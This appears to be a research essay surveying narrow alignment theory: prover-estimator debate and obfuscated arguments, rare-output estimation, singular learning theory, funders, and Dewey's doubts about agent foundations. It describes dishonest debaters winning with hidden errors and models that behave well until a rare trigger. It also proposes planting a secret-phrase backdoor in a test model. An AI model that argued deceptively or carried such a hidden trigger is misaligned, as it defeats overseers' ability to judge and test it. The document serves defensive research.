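Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems argue about an answer, breaking the dispute into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that a human judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that has written a large program. A second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the argument narrows until it depends on which version of a library the company runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

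The 2018 paper proved that a judge with limited computing power could reach correct verdicts on problems far beyond her own ability, but the proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, later ran experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Irving recalled that a dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument in which neither side could find the mistake.

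Theorists call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. If you multiply two huge primes, a quick test will show that the product isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the product is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that some range does contain a factor, but neither can say which one.

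Prover-estimator debate gives the opponent an easier task. The prover, Alice, splits her argument into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only has to give the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this on that subclaim until a human judges the last one. Alice earns points only when she is right about the direction of Bob's error. If one of her ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, and Alice gains nothing on average by challenging any of them.

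The main theorem has two parts. An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't greatly change the conclusion. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob with comparable computing power can limit her winnings.

A number, ρ, measures stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion's probability of being wrong is at most ρ × ε. When two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. A proof with ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels in the argument. For three levels, that is on the order of 64 debates for the drug claim and 1,000 for the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove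 mathematical subclaims in Lean and keep the new protocol for less exact ones.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. One version guarantees that Alice will answer more than 95% of questions correctly once training has settled. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, this requires that, on all but about 1 in 25,600 questions, she has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim. Training might work under much looser conditions, but finding out would take an experiment.

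By 2024, six years after debate was first proposed, researchers had run simpler forms of it between language models and found some signs that they help a judge reach the right answer. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still described training language models with the new protocol as an open question. They had also repaired the main theorem, because an earlier version defined stability wrongly.

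Irving said in June that current models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, and that the field has no good solution to obfuscated arguments. The protocol he helped invent is a partial solution, because it protects the judge by rejecting unstable arguments, including correct ones.

### Estimating rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, has worked on the much smaller question of how likely a model is to do something it almost never does. If a model produces a catastrophic output once in a billion runs, testers who run it a million times will almost certainly miss the problem, but a company that runs it a billion times a day should expect one such output a day.

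Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, try to estimate the probability that an input drawn at random from a given distribution leads to a certain kind of output, when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. They tested four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token (a word or part of a word) as its next output. They first ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of input, and selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each method to 65,536 runs.

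Two of the methods use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the event more likely and then gives each occurrence less weight to correct for the search. If the search makes the event 10,000 times as common, each occurrence is given a weight of 1/10,000.

A third method grew out of a theory, published by Christiano and two colleagues in 2022, about making estimates by presuming that quantities are independent. The method records the model's internal activity on each run, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns the 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to include events that the real runs missed.

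Importance sampling gave better estimates on average. Wu and Hilton were still more interested in methods like the third, because a search fails when the dangerous input is too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. We can estimate the probability of a chosen code by treating the codes as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces it. Testers could have the same difficulty with an AI system that behaves well until it recognises a rare signal.

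Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other. Suppose *x* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and *y* is *x*². The two are uncorrelated, but *x* = 0 never occurs with *y* = 1. Pairing them at random would give that combination a probability of 2 in 9. In their tests, the pairing method tended to overestimate rare events.

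They also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Their own method estimates the probability of a rare event by working through a series of less rare ones. It often beat pairing when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but pairing could do better when underestimates counted for much more. A cautious safety team might prefer the method that errs towards false alarms.

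The first test on a trained model came only two years after the theory, but two years after that, experiments still used small transformers. Wu and Hilton's inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, which are quite unlike real text, and they acknowledge that a developer worried about a single token could block it. The outputs that matter, such as a long plan carried out in many steps, are much harder to define. ARC is expanding, according to Resolution.

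### Singular learning theory

A large neural network can fit its training data in many ways, some of which may lead to very different behaviour on new inputs. Singular learning theory describes which of them a learner will favour. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing it around 2000 and set it out in a book in 2009. Classical statistics assumes that one setting of a model's parameters fits the data best, but neural networks usually have many equally good settings.

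A simple example is a network that multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, when the correct output is always zero. It is right whenever *a* = 0 or *b* = 0, so the perfect settings form two crossing lines instead of a single point. The theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, describes how quickly the volume of settings with squared error below ε shrinks as ε does. That volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so when ε is small, a smaller λ means a larger volume of nearly perfect settings. An ordinary model with two parameters has a λ of 1, and this network has a λ of ½.

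Watanabe proved how λ affects learning. Given *n* training examples, an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting by how well it explains the data, favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

*nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the solution's average loss per example. Suppose one solution has a λ of 30, while another has a λ of 10 but a loss that is 0.02 higher. The learner favours the less accurate solution until it has seen about 9,000 examples, and then switches. A model's behaviour could change suddenly in this way as it learns. A developer who saw the change coming might be able to prevent a bad one.

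In 2023 Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and others published a practical way to estimate λ in neural networks, and researchers soon tracked it through the training of small language models. This was more than twenty years after Watanabe's first results, although for most of that time few people were trying to use the theory for alignment. Murfet later directed research at Timaeus, a nonprofit set up to apply the theory to alignment. Resolution, which he co-founded, says the work now has practical applications in models with around a billion parameters.

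The theorem applies to an ideal Bayesian learner, while developers use gradient descent, and it is unclear how closely the two agree in large models. A solution with a low λ also isn't necessarily good. Resolution expects the theory to show developers when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for.

| Programme | First statement | First test on a trained model | Still missing in 2026 |
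|---|---|---|---|
| AI debate | 2018 | Debates between language models, by 2024 | Training with the newest protocol |
| Rare outputs | 2022 | Small transformers, 2024 | Realistic inputs and outputs, larger models |
| Singular learning theory | About 2000 | Neural networks, 2023 | A link between λ and good behaviour |

A narrow goal doesn't guarantee quick results. The test came soonest where researchers had a number to estimate and a way to find its true value. These dates also mark progress well short of engineering use. Resolution wrote in 2026 that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works in the most advanced models.

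### What two funders ask for

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funded alignment research through its £30 million Alignment Project. Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, says the team that ran the project was betting on building up the field. In 2026 he and others from that team joined with Timaeus to found Resolution, which launched as Sequent (Clark, *Import AI 461*, June 2026). Resolution relies less on recruiting people to the field and more on AI that can do much of the research.

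Resolution wants to prove that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training and data, and under certain assumptions about the training process. It would then bring real training as close to those assumptions as it can, even if they never hold exactly. It has given up on a complete theory of deep learning, and it doesn't expect to prove that neural networks are safe.

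Time now constrains this kind of theory more than money does. Resolution has a $160 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, though $52 million of it depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing power. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028, two years after its launch. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years of June 2026. Resolution could therefore reach full size only around the time he expects superintelligence, when its work would already be needed.

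Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) narrowed the problem differently when it launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, asking for guarantees about what an AI system does in one setting, such as an electricity grid. People would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen to it. Before anyone acted on the AI's plan, the AI would have to supply a proof that the plan met the specification, or a limit on the risk of violating it. This approach doesn't require a theory of how the AI works inside, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the grid is.

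### How narrow results can fail

A result tested on weak systems may not hold for much stronger ones. Irving expects a sharp change when AI passes the level at which people can supervise it. He told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist, but that when the researchers also trained it to write poetry, it would readily write racist poems. ARC's experiments are especially open to this objection because they used models with at most four layers. The debate theorem is less open to it, because the theorem compares Bob's computing power with Alice's and holds however powerful they are.

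Its assumptions may still fail in practice. If Alice's argument turns out to be unstable, the protocol rejects it, which makes debate less useful but not less safe. Theorists should look for assumptions that are similarly harmless when they fail. Some of the theorem's other assumptions are not. The guarantee about correct answers applies only once training has reached an equilibrium, where neither debater can do much better by changing strategy. Resolution notes that debate is useless if practical training can't reach a safe equilibrium. The theorem also assumes human judgement is correct in the last round, but people make systematic mistakes.

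Researchers can also end up choosing easy problems over important ones, because easy problems produce results that they can publish and funders can count. Resolution believes most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and it worries that urgent work on current models could draw its own staff away from theory.

One safeguard is to choose a small problem that contains the difficulty of the large one. For ARC, the difficulty is a dangerous input that nobody can find. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, methods that searched for inputs performed best, so the results are weak evidence about the case that matters most, where search fails.

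### Dewey's doubts about relevance

A theory can be ready in time and still not be useful. In 2017 Daniel Dewey raised this possibility about highly reliable agent design, a part of MIRI's agent foundations research that sought a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. Dewey led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had given MIRI a grant.

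Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing descriptions were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about advanced AI they didn't understand. But he thought that even if the research matured, it had only about a 20% chance of significantly helping anyone build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% because other approaches might make the research unnecessary.

He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone design or fix an AI system. Few AI researchers outside MIRI were enthusiastic, and most of the reviewers and advisers his organisation had consulted were not. He thought it more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

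These objections would hold even if agent design were certain to mature before the deadline, and Dewey's estimate would still be 10%. If its chance of maturing in time were 38%, the earlier figure for agent foundations with a wide range of lags, the combined chance would be about 4%. But the two doubts are connected, because Dewey thought the research was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon and so looked more like the machine learning of 2017. A short timeline therefore makes a general theory of agents less likely both to be ready in time and to apply, while it makes narrow theories of neural networks more likely to be relevant.

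Nate Soares replied that he expected a better basic understanding to help with many foreseeable failures at once, rather than each theoretical problem to match one particular failure. He also expected it to prevent small early mistakes that are hard to undo. He compared those mistakes to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security flaws decades later. He cited the work of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes as examples of useful basic theory.

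AI has since developed more as Dewey expected. Companies train language models on human writing and on people's judgements of the models' answers. This is evidence against agent design as a description of current systems, but it doesn't show that learning from people will be enough when people can no longer judge the answers. Obfuscated arguments are one reason to doubt that it will be.

A mathematician commenting on Manheim's 2023 defense of agent foundations compared the field to quantum mechanics, a strange theory that people need only where ordinary intuition fails. He expected alignment problems to arrive in waves, with agent foundations most useful in the later ones. Another commenter said the field was already about real agents, including animals and markets, and studied ideal ones mainly because the mathematics was easier.

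Dewey still wanted MIRI's research to continue at about the same size, because few others would fund it and people he respected were more optimistic than he was. His former employer, now called Coefficient Giving, is Resolution's only funder so far. Irving lists agent foundations among Resolution's first research areas, and Resolution expects to apply some of the field's ideas to language models without waiting for a complete theory of agents.

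### Setting a goal and a stopping point

Before a theoretical project starts, its researchers and funder can agree on four things.

1. Who will use the result, and what they will do differently because of it.
2. When they need it.
3. The first test on a trained model, which the theory must be able to fail.
4. The finding that would end the project.

The natural user of rare-output estimation is the team at an AI company that decides whether to release a model. If the team expects 10 billion runs and will accept a 1% chance of even one catastrophic output, it needs to know that the probability per run is below 1 in a trillion. That is a thousandth of the probability of the rarest events Wu and Hilton tested. The pairing method could in principle reach that range with a million runs, which a company can afford, but getting accurate estimates is harder.

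The earlier estimates put the deadline at the end of 2027, about 2031 or 2044. A project that begins in late 2026 is very unlikely to meet the earliest date, so it should aim for 2031. That leaves time for a first test by the end of 2027, tests on larger models by 2029, and two years to build the method into the company's release checks.

For the first test, researchers could train two copies of a billion-parameter language model and plant in one of them a harmful response that only a secret phrase triggers. They would choose a phrase that appears in about one in a trillion randomly generated inputs. They would therefore know roughly how likely the harmful response is without running the model a trillion times, and a search would be unlikely to find the phrase. To pass, the method would have to estimate this probability to within a factor of ten for the altered copy and give a much lower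 estimate for the clean copy.

The researchers could repeat this with twenty pairs of models and different kinds of phrase. If the method can't identify the altered copy in at least 15 of the 20 pairs by the end of 2028, the project should stop. This is a low bar, though guessing would meet it only about 2% of the time. The project should also stop if a search does as well on phrases chosen to defeat the search, because developers already use searches to find bad inputs and train against them. If no release team will say in advance what estimate would make it delay a model, the researchers should find another user before running the first test.
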